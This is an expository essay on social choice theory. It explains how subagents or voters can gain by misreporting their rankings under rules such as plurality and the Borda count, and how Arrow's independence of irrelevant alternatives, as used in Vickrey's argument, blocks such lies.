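# Strategy-proofness in combining subagents' reports: how misreporting pays and how independence of irrelevant alternatives blocks it

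## Composite agents, reports and rules for combining them

In social choice theory and mechanism design, the fields that study how to turn many preferences into one decision, a decision rule is strategy-proof if no participant can get a better result by misstating what it wants. The participants are usually voters or bidders, but they can also be parts of a single decision-maker, such as the departments of a firm, the members of a committee or, on some accounts, the competing drives of one mind. Most familiar voting rules are not strategy-proof, and much of the theory concerns conditions that remove some of the opportunities to gain by lying. One such condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which roughly requires that the choice between two options not depend on a third.

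### A decision with three subagents

A small firm has money for one project next year. It can launch a new product, repair its old software or save the cash. Three departments have a say, and their true preferences are as follows.

| Department | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Launch | Repair | Save |
| Engineering | Repair | Save | Launch |
| Finance | Save | Repair | Launch |

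The firm is a composite agent, a decision-maker that computes its choices from the reports of its parts. Each department is a subagent with its own preferences, which it reports by sending the chief executive a ranking of the three projects. The chief executive applies a fixed rule. The project with the most first places wins, and a tie goes to whichever tied project comes earliest in the order launch, repair, save. If all three departments report truthfully, each project gets one first place, so the firm launches the product under the tie-break.

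Each subagent has a true preference and sends a report, and the rule turns the reports into an action. The chief executive sees only the reports, so finance can misreport, which means sending a report that differs from its true preference. Finance likes the launch least. If it claims to rank repair first and save second, repair has two first places and wins, and finance gets its middle option instead of its worst. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, calls this strategic voting, in which a voter secures an outcome he prefers by misrepresenting his preferences.

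### Where the picture comes from

It is easy to see a firm or committee as a composite agent, since its parts are people and their reports are memos and votes. Applying this picture to a single mind takes more argument. Marvin Minsky made the best-known attempt in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Its *Prologue* describes a mind as many small processes, which he calls agents, each mindless on its own. In the section *Conflict*, he imagines a child playing with blocks, with one agent, Builder, that wants the tower taller and another, Wrecker, that wants to smash it now. If they quarrel for long, they weaken the agent above them both, Play-with-Blocks, until a rival such as Eat or Sleep may take over. These subagents have opposed aims, but they do not report to anybody, so Minsky's account has no rule for combining reports in the sense that matters for strategy-proofness.

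The online essay *Why Subagents?* gives a more formal reason to model one agent as several. Its example is someone who keeps pepperoni pizza when offered mushroom, and keeps mushroom when offered pepperoni, without being indifferent between the two. No ordinary utility function over toppings describes this person, but a committee of two does if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and any change needs the consent of both. The essay extends the point to any preferences without cycles, provided the number of options is finite.

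In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) ask what a person should do when unsure which moral theory is true. They propose that she imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and do what the parliament would decide after bargaining and a vote. They credit the idea to Nick Bostrom. In their running example, Kira must order dinner. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% to one that adds vertebrates, 10% to one that adds all animals, and 20% to a flat prohibition on pork. With the same credences, she orders different dishes under different rules. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on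 the lentil curry, because no delegate objects to it strongly, though many would prefer another dish.

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, puts more weight on whether the parts can trust one another. His post *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain, and he thinks companies and countries can work the same way. He describes the idea as "speculative and vague". In a 2025 sketch, which he also presented as half-formed, he added that the procedure for combining subagents should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each subagent does best by following it honestly.

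Ngo starts from the standard view that a group of expected-utility maximisers should merge into one larger maximiser, whose utility is a weighted average of theirs. Suppose Alice and Bob each want only cake, and each values every extra slice as much as the last. The merged agent then gives all the cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob, or does not care who gets it. Another problem is that, in general, the only way to learn someone's utilities is to ask, and they may lie. Ngo would rather give each subagent some lasting control, such as a type of decision that it alone makes, or a vote between two options. For a whole agent, he suggests a prediction market to settle beliefs, an auction in which subagents bid to carry out plans, and voting to settle values.

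Ngo also reaches much the same design through active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent's goals are predictions so rigid that it acts to make them come true. He conjectures, but has not proved, that the two approaches converge. Readers raised a serious objection: two agents that merge should want a deal that neither could improve on without making the other worse off, and the deals that achieve this are the ones that produce a utility maximiser, perhaps after a coin toss. Replying to a similar comment, Ngo largely granted the point for idealised bargaining but worried about less ideal bargaining, where each side gains by overstating how hard it is to provide it with cake. Non-ideal bargaining seems the right place to locate the disagreement, and it can be studied without accepting the rest of his theory of agency.

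### Profiles, rules and two conditions on them

A profile is a list of reports, one from each subagent. The three departments' rankings form a profile, and finance's misreport turns it into a different one. A choice rule is a function from profiles to one chosen action, like the firm's count of first places with its tie-break. A ranking rule is a function from profiles to one collective ranking of all the actions. If the chief executive ranked the projects by their number of first places, with the same tie-break, the firm would have a ranking rule, and truthful reports would produce the ranking launch, repair, save. Economists usually call a choice rule a social choice function and a ranking rule a social welfare function.

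A ranking rule orders all the options, which is more than most decisions need. Bonanno writes in *Misrepresentation of Preferences* that if the purpose of a vote is to arrive at some choice, a complete ranking is unnecessary. The difference between ranking and choosing matters here because "independence of irrelevant alternatives" refers to two conditions, one on ranking rules and another on choices when options are removed from a list.

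The Pareto condition rules out decisions that everyone would want to reverse. If every subagent ranks *x* above *y*, the condition requires a choice rule not to choose *y* and a ranking rule to put *x* above *y*. For example, if all three departments prefer repairing to saving, the firm must not save. The firm's rule satisfies this because no department then puts saving first.

A rule is dictatorial if it always follows the preferences of one fixed subagent. If the firm did whatever finance ranked first in every profile, finance would be a dictator. Sales is not a dictator, even though it gets its favourite when all three departments are truthful, because it loses when engineering and finance agree on something else.

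### Dominant strategies and equilibria

A dominant strategy is a report that does at least as well for its sender as any other, whatever the others report. A rule is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every subagent. In symbols, *f* is the choice rule, *t* is a subagent's true ranking, *r* is any other ranking it might send, and *s* is the others' reports. The rule is strategy-proof if every subagent with true ranking *t* likes *f*(*t*, *s*) at least as much as *f*(*r*, *s*), for every *t*, *r* and *s*. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* gives a more intuitive version of the test, in which telling the truth must be optimal even for someone who already knows what the others have reported.

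Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof. Suppose saving is not an option and the departments vote between launch and repair. A department's vote either changes nothing or moves the result towards the project it voted for, so voting for the project it likes less can never help it.

The firm's rule fails with three projects, as finance's misreport showed. Engineering also has a reason to misreport, since it too ranks the launch last and could stop it by putting saving first. But if engineering backs saving while finance backs repair, the three projects tie again and the launch goes ahead. Each department's best report therefore depends on what the other reports, so each has to guess, which it wouldn't need to do if it had a dominant strategy.

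Strategy-proofness is easy to achieve if nothing else is required. A dictatorial rule is strategy-proof because the dictator gets its favourite by telling the truth and nobody else's report has any effect. A rule under which the firm launches the product whatever anyone reports is also strategy-proof, but it violates the Pareto condition whenever all three departments would rather repair. It is harder to find rules that are strategy-proof and also respond sensibly to more than one subagent.

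A weaker standard requires only that truth-telling be a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. Suppose finance comes to share engineering's ranking, with repair first, saving second and the launch last. If everyone is truthful, repair wins by two to one and no department can do better by lying, so truth-telling is an equilibrium. But it is not a dominant strategy for finance. If engineering puts saving first, out of malice or by mistake, finance's honest report produces a three-way tie that results in the launch, its last choice. Finance would then do better to put saving first as well.

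Subagents often do not know one another's preferences. For that case, *Mechanism Design* calls truth a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if telling it gives each participant the best expected result, given shared probabilities about the others' preferences and the assumption that the others are truthful. A designer who settles for this condition must get those probabilities right and trust that all participants expect one another to be truthful.

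"Incentive-compatible" can refer to either standard, so it is worth checking which one a writer means. Ngo's favourite example is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. A cutter who knows nothing about the chooser does well to cut pieces she values equally. But if she likes every part of the cake and knows that the chooser wants only the chocolate half, she can cut a small piece with slightly more than half the chocolate, which he will take, and keep nearly three quarters of the cake. The method protects both of them from a bad share but is not strategy-proof.

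### Why direct reports are enough

Instead of collecting rankings, the firm could hold several rounds of meetings, let the departments trade favours, or have them bid for the budget. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to examine these procedures one by one. If a procedure gives every subagent a dominant strategy, and the resulting actions match a choice rule, then asking the subagents for their preferences and applying that rule directly is strategy-proof. If the procedure reaches those actions only in equilibrium, truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the direct version.

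*Mechanism Design* presents the argument by adding a layer between the subagents and the original procedure. Each subagent tells the layer what it wants, and the layer then plays the original procedure on its behalf, as well as anyone with those preferences could. A subagent that lied would only make the layer play for the wrong preferences. So if no strategy-proof rule for direct reports yields a certain pattern of decisions, no sequence of meetings, however elaborate, will yield it in dominant strategies.

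If the original procedure has several equilibria, the direct version is guaranteed to preserve only the one the designer picks. The chapter's example is an auction with two bidders, each of whom values the item at 2 or 2.5 with equal chance and may bid only 1 or 2. The higher bidder wins and pays her bid, and a coin flip settles ties. In one equilibrium both always bid 1, and in another both always bid 2, so in both cases chance decides who gets the item. In a third, each bids 2 only when she values the item at 2.5, so if their values differ, the item goes to the bidder who values it more. The principle also assumes that participants can work out their best strategy, however complicated the procedure is. According to the chapter's summary, this assumption is often untenable when there are too many possible strategies to search.

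### When misreporting is not a problem

If the aggregator can read the subagents' preferences directly, they can't gain anything by misreporting them. *Mechanism Design* notes that when preferences are public, all that remains is to find the best outcome. A chief executive who could see what the finance department really wanted would still have to choose a rule for combining the departments' preferences, and that choice might be difficult, but the department could not sway the result by misstating its ranking.

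The moral parliament is close to this case. Newberry and Ord recognise that most voting systems reward misrepresentation, but they say in a footnote that the modeller can avoid the problem by deciding what the delegates know and do. They also have the delegates bargain in the belief that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This belief encourages compromise, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Newberry and Ord admit that real members of parliament would see through this. Kira can stipulate what her delegates believe because she is imagining them, but a firm cannot do the same with its finance department.

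The problem also does not arise if the subagents do not respond to incentives. Minsky's agents do simple things that need "no mind or thought at all", and nothing in that description suggests that Wrecker would strategically overstate its wish to smash the tower. Ngo has to make the stronger assumption that subagents understand their situation well enough to pursue their own interests. He finds this plausible for large subagents, such as a broad worldview within an AI system, and less plausible the smaller they are.

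## How a false ranking can change the decision

Finance stopped the product launch by naming a false favourite. If the rule also counts lower places, a subagent can change the decision while reporting its favourite honestly. The Borda count is the standard example of such a rule. Each subagent ranks all the actions. Each action earns points for its position in every ranking, and the highest total wins. With four actions, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0.

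### A worked example

Three subagents must choose among actions A, B, C and D. Their true rankings are as follows.

| Subagent | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | A | C | D |
| 3 | B | A | D | C |

If everyone is truthful, A gets 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points and B gets 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, so B wins. Subagent 1 prefers A. It already gives A the maximum, so it cannot raise A's total, but it can lower B's by reporting A C D B.

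| Report of subagent 1 | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D (true) | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1 | B |
| A C D B (false) | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | A |

Subagent 1 ranked A above B both times and the other two reports stayed the same, so two subagents still prefer B to A and one still prefers A to B. Only the positions of C and D relative to B changed, and no subagent wanted C or D chosen. By moving them between A and B, subagent 1 increased A's lead over B in its own report from one point to three, which was enough to overturn B's one-point lead in the total. A rule that compared A with B by counting how many reports prefer each would have favoured B both times, so pairwise comparison stops this lie.

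Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *Strategic Manipulation in Elections*, work through almost the same example and give a simple procedure for finding the lie. The liar puts its favourite first, then fills each lower place with any action that still lets the favourite win outright. Subagent 1 cannot put B second, because B would win with 8 points, so it puts C there. It cannot put B third either, because B would tie with A at 7, so D goes third and B last. Under the Borda count, this procedure finds a successful lie whenever one exists. For a few other rules the search is hard in the worst case, but Procaccia and colleagues point out that it could still be easy in almost every real election.

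Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the rule to the French Academy of Sciences in the eighteenth century, answered this criticism by saying that his scheme was "intended for only honest men". According to Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, the Academy tried the rule and gave it up because it was so easy to manipulate. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, reports that the parliament of Kiribati later used the rule to select presidential candidates. He lists among its known weaknesses that voters can rank their favourite's nearest rival last.

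### Burying and compromising

Subagent 1's lie is burying, which means ranking a strong rival falsely low so that something better wins. Finance's lie was compromising, which means ranking an acceptable option falsely high so that it wins instead of something worse. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) uses both terms and credits them to Blake Cretney, who ran a website on voting methods.

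Menton and Singh (2018), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, describe an early example of compromising, from a murder trial in the Roman senate around 105 CE. One bloc of senators wanted to acquit the accused, another to banish him and a third to execute him. The senate would normally have voted first on guilt and then on the punishment, which would probably have led to banishment. Pliny the Younger, who led the slightly larger acquittal bloc, persuaded the senate to hold a single three-way vote instead. The senators who wanted an execution saw that voting for it would lead to an acquittal, so they voted for banishment.

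In Grossi's numerical version of the story, 102 senators favour acquittal, 101 favour banishment and 100 favour death, and the last group likes acquittal least. If everyone votes honestly, acquittal wins with 102 votes. If the 100 who favour death vote for banishment instead, banishment wins with 201.

### What a profitable misreport needs

The lie works only if the honest result is close enough for one report to overturn. With four actions, subagent 1 can take at most two points from B and cannot add any to A, so it could not have overturned a three-point lead. With ten actions, the same lie could take eight points from B. Burying B takes away one more point for each extra action that subagent 1 can rank between A and B, even if that action has no chance of winning.

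Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, measure this power as the number of extra copies of the liar's honest report that would serve the liar at least as well as the lie. In the example, that number is two. The first extra report of A B C D ties A and B at 10 points, and the second puts A ahead by 13 to 12. They prove that under the Borda count the number is never more than the number of options minus two, however many voters there are. Under plurality, the firm's rule of counting first places, it can be about half the number of voters, because the extra honest votes may all go to a favourite that starts far behind.

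They also show that no rule that treats voters equally, and under which every option can win, guarantees a lower figure than Borda's for electorates of every size. But this is a worst-case measure of how much a voter can gain by lying, and it doesn't measure how often lying helps.

The liar also needs to know something about the other reports. Suppose subagent 1 tells the same lie, A C D B, but the others report B C A D and C B A D. An honest report would have given B 7 points, C 6 and A 5, so subagent 1 would have got its second choice, B. The lie cuts B to 5 and raises C to 7, so subagent 1 gets its third choice, C.

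The test for strategy-proofness leaves out this risk by assuming that the liar knows every other report. Grossi thinks this assumption is unrealistic in general but reasonable for small committees, or where opinion polls are accurate. He adds that a designer who cannot tell how much a liar will know should assume the worst. That advice seems right for most composite agents, since departments that have worked together for years usually have a fair idea of what the others want.

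Finally, the rule has to respond to the part of the report that the liar changes. Burying B achieves nothing under plurality, which counts only first choices. Green-Armytage gives an example in which 49% of voters support a right-of-centre candidate and the rest divide between a centre-left candidate and a left-wing one. Under plurality, the right-of-centre candidate wins if everyone is honest, but the left-wing candidate's supporters can compromise and elect the centre-left candidate with 51%. Under the Borda count, the centre-left candidate wins if everyone is honest, so the left-wing candidate's supporters no longer need to compromise, but the right-of-centre candidate's supporters can bury her and get their own candidate elected.

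### When several subagents lie

Now suppose both sides lie. Two subagents have the true ranking A B C D and two have B A C D. If all four are honest, A and B tie at 10 points and C has 4. But each side can see that ranking the other's favourite last would break the tie in its own favour. The first two therefore report A C D B, and the other two report B C D A. The totals are A 6, B 6, C 8 and D 4, so C wins, even though all four subagents truly prefer both A and B to C.

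The result depends on which pairs lie.

| | B's supporters are honest | B's supporters bury A |
|---|---|---|
| **A's supporters are honest** | A and B tie | B wins |
| **A's supporters bury B** | A wins | C wins |

Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each side does better by burying if the other side is honest, and by being honest if the other side is burying. When all four are lying, one of A's supporters could stop C from winning by going back to its true ranking, which would give B 8 points to C's 7. But then B would win, so A's supporter has reason to wait for one of B's supporters to back down first.

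A lie can also backfire when only one side tells it. Suppose nine subagents rank three actions, and each ranking gives 2 points to first place, 1 to second and 0 to third. Five have the true ranking A B C, two have B C A and two have C B A. Honest reports give A 10 points, B 11 and C 6, so B wins. If two or three of the five report A C B instead, A wins. If all five do, B falls to 6 points and C wins with 11, so the liars get the action they like least.

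*Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (2013) calls this overshooting. It also shows that with at least four options, a group can undershoot, meaning that a lie makes things worse because too few members tell it. Some lies carry no risk of overshooting. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes a burying scheme under minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. In that scheme, the favourite still wins no matter how many of its supporters join in.

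### The costs of strategic reporting

Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, give two reasons for wanting a strategy-proof rule. One is that a rule can produce the outcomes its designer intended only if its inputs are accurate, and strategic reports distort them. The four subagents who buried each other's favourites are an extreme case. All four ranked C second in their reports, so a chief executive who saw only the reports would think C was a popular compromise. The executive couldn't detect the mistake from the reports, because four honest subagents could have sent the same rankings.

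A false ranking does not always make the decision worse. In Grossi's numbers, 201 of the 303 Roman senators preferred banishment to acquittal, and 203 preferred banishment to death. Banishment therefore had the best claim to be the senate's choice, but it won only because 100 senators misreported, which corrected a fault in plurality voting. A designer who wants such results would still do better to find a rule that produces them from honest reports, because people lie to help themselves, and this only sometimes helps the group.

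Strategic voting also makes voting harder for the participants. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that conscientious voters already struggle to work out what they want themselves, and the problem becomes much harder if they also have to know what others want and how those others will vote. Their example is a stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries, in which Donald Trump has 40% support, Marco Rubio 35% and John Kasich 25%. Trump wins under plurality, although the other 60% all rank him last. Kasich's supporters can stop him by voting for Rubio, but they have to realise this and coordinate.

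Rubio's supporters could also give up their favorite and back Kasich, since they prefer him to Trump. But if both groups switch at once, Trump still wins, just as the firm's launch would go ahead if engineering and finance backed different alternatives to it.

These calculations have no natural stopping point. As Grossi observes, a voter who knows that someone else has reason to lie will adjust her own ballot, which may give the other person reason to adjust again. This takes time away from the decision itself. In the firm, a finance department busy guessing what engineering will report has less time to find out whether the old software needs repairing.

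## How independence of irrelevant alternatives blocks the false ranking

Subagent 1 turned a win for B into a win for A by moving C and D. The lie would have achieved nothing under a rule that ignored C and D when comparing A with B. Only one of the two conditions called "independence of irrelevant alternatives" requires a rule to ignore them.

### Two conditions with one name

Arrow's independence applies to ranking rules. If every subagent keeps the same order between *x* and *y* from one profile to another, the collective ranking must also keep its order between them, however much the profiles differ elsewhere. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed this in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) as one of five conditions on any reasonable way of combining preferences.

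Contraction independence requires that if a rule chooses *x* from a list of actions, it must still choose *x* after other actions are removed. In symbols, let *f*(*P*, *Y*) be the choice from the list *Y* when the profile is *P*. If *f*(*P*, *Y*) = *x*, and *Y*′ is a shorter version of *Y* that still contains *x*, then *f*(*P*, *Y*′) = *x*. Dasgupta and Maskin use this version of independence, which they trace to John Nash. They note that it is not equivalent to Arrow's, which compares two profiles rather than two lists under the same profile.

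A rule can satisfy either condition without the other. Suppose the aggregator scores all four actions once by the Borda count and then takes the highest-scoring action that is still available. This rule satisfies contraction independence, because removing other actions leaves the top scorer ahead of the rest. It violates Arrow's independence, because subagent 1's lie puts A ahead of B even though no subagent has changed its reported order of A and B. Contraction independence therefore does not block the lie.

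Arrow's independence can also hold when contraction independence fails. Suppose the firm follows the sales department's ranking when all three projects are available and the finance department's ranking when only two are. For any given list, the collective order of two projects depends only on how one department ranks those two, so Arrow's independence holds. But the firm launches the product when all three options are available, and if saving is removed, it follows finance and repairs the software instead. The example is artificial. A firm that kept a single collective ranking and always chose the highest available project would automatically satisfy contraction independence.

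Arrow's defence of his condition blurred the difference. He imagines that a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings. He argues that the officials should surely delete the dead candidate's name and work from what remains, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. In his numerical example, two voters rank four candidates *x y z w* and a third ranks them *z w x y*, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places. Candidate *x* wins with 10 points to *z*'s 8. If *y* drops out and the officials score the remaining names again, *x* and *z* tie, even though every voter ranked *y* below *x*.

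In both stories, the list changes but no voter changes their mind. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives?*, concludes, as two earlier critics had, that the dead candidate does not illustrate Arrow's condition. He thinks "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name for the condition.

Arrow's condition is still often confused with contraction independence. Menton and Singh illustrate Arrow's condition with an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry on hearing that there was also cherry. His choices violate contraction independence, because he picks blueberry from all three pies but apple when cherry is unavailable. Man and Takayama, in *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem*, avoid the confusion by imposing two separate requirements, one on preferences over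 unavailable options and the other on consistency between choices.

Contraction independence is worth having in its own right because it prevents vote splitting. In Dasgupta and Maskin's version of the 2016 primaries, a runoff between the top two candidates would have eliminated Kasich and then elected Rubio over Trump. But Trump's supporters ranked Kasich second, so if Trump had not been on the ballot, Kasich would have beaten Rubio with 65% of the vote. Rubio's runoff win therefore depends on Trump, a losing candidate, being on the ballot.

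The condition is less compelling for a single chooser who learns something from the list of options. Blin adapts an example from Luce and Raiffa, in which a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant asks for steak rather than spaghetti, then discovers that the restaurant also serves lobster. The lobster suggests that the kitchen is good, so the diner reasonably switches to the spaghetti.

### Vickrey's argument

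Arrow set aside the possibility of strategic reports. Ten years later, the economist William Vickrey took it up in *Utility, Strategy, and Social Decision Rules* (1960), where he discusses relaxing the independence condition and then strategic misrepresentation. As Menton and Singh quote him, he considered it clear that ranking rules are "immune to strategy" if they satisfy non-perversity and independence and are "limited to rankings as arguments".

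Non-perversity means that raising *y* against *x* in a subagent's report never lowers *y* against *x* in the collective ranking. A rule is limited to rankings if subagents report only which actions they prefer to others, without numbers for how strongly they prefer them. Independence here means Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. The composite agent is assumed to carry out the top action in the collective ranking.

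To prove Vickrey's claim, suppose it is false. Some subagent gets *x* by reporting honestly, gets *y* by reporting falsely, and truly prefers *y*.

1. The honest collective ranking must have *x* above *y*, since *x* came top. The collective ranking after the lie must have *y* above *x*.
2. Only the liar's report changed. By independence, the collective order of *x* and *y* could change only if the liar changed its own reported order of *x* and *y*.
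3. The liar's true ranking has *y* above *x*, so its false one must have *x* above *y*. The lie therefore lowered *y* against *x*.
4. By non-perversity, lowering *y* against *x* in a report cannot raise *y* against *x* collectively. But *y* did rise above *x*, which is a contradiction, so no such lie exists.

The argument holds even if a lie changes the whole ranking. Arrow's version of non-perversity covers only reports that raise one action and leave everything else in place, but by independence the other changes cannot affect the collective order of *x* and *y*. If the collective ranking has ties, the firm can break them by a fixed order of projects, as before, and the proof still works. The proof also covers several subagents lying together. If they all prefer *y* to *x*, any of them that changed its order of *x* and *y* must have lowered *y*, which cannot have helped.

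Step 2 rules out both kinds of lie from the previous section. When subagent 1 buried B, it still ranked A above B, as in its true ranking. When finance compromised, it ranked repair above launch in both its honest report and its false one. Both lies leave the order of the two actions at stake unchanged, so independence alone blocks them. The only other lie is to reverse that order, and non-perversity makes that useless.

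Arrow and Blin describe an independent rule as, in effect, holding a separate vote on each pair of actions, settled only by how the reports rank that pair. With four actions, there are six votes. Blin proves that the rules that work this way are exactly the independent ones. The votes need not be simple majorities. The firm might, for example, let finance win whenever one other department agrees with it. As the earlier example of launch against repair showed, a vote between two options gives nobody a reason to vote for the one they like less, provided that a vote for an option never counts against it. Independence also stops a lie about one pair from affecting the vote on another.

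Pairwise majority, which puts *x* above *y* whenever more reports rank *x* above *y* than the reverse, satisfies all three of Vickrey's conditions. In the Borda example, it keeps B ahead of A no matter where subagent 1 places C and D. B also beats C and D whatever subagent 1 reports, because the other two subagents rank B first. B is therefore a Condorcet winner, an action that beats every other action in head-to-head majority comparisons.

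When everyone reports honestly, the rule also gives finance the software repair it lied to get. Repair beats the launch by two votes to one, with engineering and finance in favour, and beats saving by two to one, with sales and engineering in favour. Finance would prefer to save the cash, but it already ranks saving first, so it can't win that vote by misreporting.

However, pairwise majority does not always produce a ranking. Majorities can prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, and then no action ranks first. Vickrey argues that any rule meeting the three conditions is safe from lies, but few rules meet all three.

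### Why all three conditions are needed

If any one of the three conditions fails, a lie can pay even when the other two hold.

| Rule | Independent? | Non-perverse? | Only rankings? | A lie that can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | Yes | Yes | Ranking a strong rival last |
| Sales's ranking turned upside down | Yes | No | Yes | Reporting the reverse of the truth |
| Highest total of reported grades | Yes | Yes | No | Exaggerating |

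The Borda count uses only rankings and never penalises an action for rising in a report. Subagent 1's lie still works because the positions of C and D affect the comparison of A with B.

Suppose the chief executive distrusts the sales department so much that she reverses its ranking and ignores everyone else's. The collective order of any two projects depends only on how sales ranks those two, so the rule satisfies independence. But if sales honestly ranks the launch first and saving last, the firm saves the cash. Sales can get the launch by ranking it last. This lie works because the rule reverses the ranking, and it would work even if there were no third project.

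Menton and Singh write that independence and strategic behaviour are mutually exclusive. The upside-down rule is a counterexample, but the passage they quote from Vickrey includes the condition that excludes this rule.

For the last row, suppose two subagents grade *x* and *y* from 1 to 10 and the higher total wins. Dasgupta and Maskin consider someone who thinks *x* is worth 8 and *y* is worth 7. If the first subagent reports those grades and the second gives *x* 4 and *y* 6, *y* wins by 13 to 12. If the first subagent instead reports 10 for *x* and 1 for *y*, *x* wins by 14 to 7. The first subagent still ranks *x* above *y* in its false report, and there is no third action whose rank it could have changed.

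Adding grades is "independent" in the sense that the comparison of *x* with *y* uses only the grades given to *x* and *y*. It fails Arrow's condition as stated above, under which only their order may count. Vickrey's restriction to rankings makes the two senses equivalent, since a ranking shows only which of *x* and *y* is higher. In the other direction, Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if a rule nearly always produces a clear winner and neither individuals nor groups can gain by lying, it must depend only on rankings.

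Independence of irrelevant alternatives thus blocks one of three ways a subagent can gain by misreporting, which is to change how the rule ranks two actions by lying about other actions. A designer who adopts it still has to check that the rule never counts support for an action against it and that subagents cannot get more weight by claiming to care more.

### Condorcet's objection to Borda

The link between independence and lying is older than Arrow's theorem. According to Blin, Borda made his remark about honest men in reply to the Marquis de Condorcet, who had pointed out that his method was easy to manipulate. Others had tried to secure honesty directly. Menton and Singh report that Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century mystic who designed pairwise elections for church offices, recorded that voters had to swear an oath to vote sincerely.

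Condorcet looked for a better rule instead. As Blin paraphrases him, someone who ranks *x* above *y* above *z* makes three elementary statements: that *x* is better than *y*, that *y* is better than *z*, and that *x* is better than *z*. When *x* and *y* are the only candidates, a 55% vote for *x* can only mean that 55% of voters think *x* is better than *y*. Condorcet wanted to keep this clarity with more candidates, so he required the result between *x* and *y* to depend only on the statements about *x* and *y*. Arrow later formulated the same condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, without knowing of Condorcet's work.

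Blin claims that manipulation was Condorcet's main reason for the requirement, but his evidence is indirect. Condorcet wrote about juries and about finding the most probable "true" judgement of a group, and Blin reads this search for the truth as a search for a rule that liars cannot exploit. But a jury can also miss the truth through honest error, and much of Condorcet's work on probability concerns individuals' chances of getting the answer right. Condorcet plainly saw that Borda's method rewarded lying and wanted pairwise comparisons, but Blin's paraphrase does not establish that he wanted them for that reason.

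Blin's argument for wanting independence today does not depend on this history. Arrow defended the condition with an example that did not fit it. Blin thinks manipulation is a better example, since hardly anybody would argue that a rule should reward lying. Manipulation also partly justifies Arrow's example of the dead candidate. Arrow took preferences as given, so a candidate's death could not change them. But strategic voters may well change the preferences they report when the list of candidates changes, because each new candidate gives them another name to move up or down their rankings. Blin notes that parties already act on this when they bargain to keep third candidates out of a race.

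He also cites Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that strategy-proof voting procedures correspond one-to-one with ranking rules that satisfy independence and the Pareto condition. The theorem applies when there are at least three options and voters may hold any ranking, and it implies that independence is necessary for strategy-proofness as well as helpful.

### What independence throws away

Critics of Arrow's independence condition usually complain that it discards information about how strongly subagents feel. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that a ranking contains some of this information. Suppose an outsider knows that a subagent values three actions at 10, 6 and 1, but not which action has which value. If the subagent ranks *z* between *x* and *y*, then *x* and *y* are worth 10 and 1, a gap of 9. If it ranks *z* last, the gap is 4, and if it ranks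 *z* first, the gap is 5. Maskin proves that the expected gap is larger when *z* lies in between, provided the outsider has no prior reason to distinguish the three actions.

He therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified independence. It requires the collective order of *x* and *y* to stay the same between two profiles only if every subagent ranks *x* and *y* in the same order in both, with the same number of actions between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition because the amount each report adds to *x*'s lead over *y* depends only on their order and the number of actions between them.

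Modified independence still prevents vote splitting. In one of Maskin's examples, 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump. Trump wins under plurality, though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the last group moves Rubio from first place to last, Kasich wins. No voter ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump in either profile, so modified independence does not allow this change in the winner, and plurality violates it.

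Maskin's main theorem is that the Borda count is the only ranking rule that satisfies modified independence and several milder conditions, such as treating all voters and all options alike. Another of these conditions requires that if separate groups arrive at the same strict ranking, the top option in that ranking also comes top when the groups combine. Maskin reports that without this condition other rules qualify, including one Gabriel Gendler devised for three options. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters, with a new condition in place of continuity.

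Readmitting the Borda count lets burying work again, as another of Maskin's examples shows. Suppose 45 voters rank *x y z* and 55 rank *y x z*, with 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places. Then *y* beats *x* by 255 points to 245. If the 45 instead rank *x z y*, *y* falls to 210 and *x* wins. Maskin takes the second profile as a sign that the 45 may care a great deal about getting *x* rather than *y*. But voters who care only slightly can get *x* elected by submitting the same ranking, so an aggregator that treats the position of *z* as evidence of strong feeling also rewards those who fake it.

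Maskin also objects to rules that add up reported utilities, partly because people have reason to distort their reports even when there are only two options. The Borda count is less exposed to this problem, since with two options it is the same as majority voting. Whether readmitting it is worth the risk of misreporting depends on how far the designer trusts the subagents.

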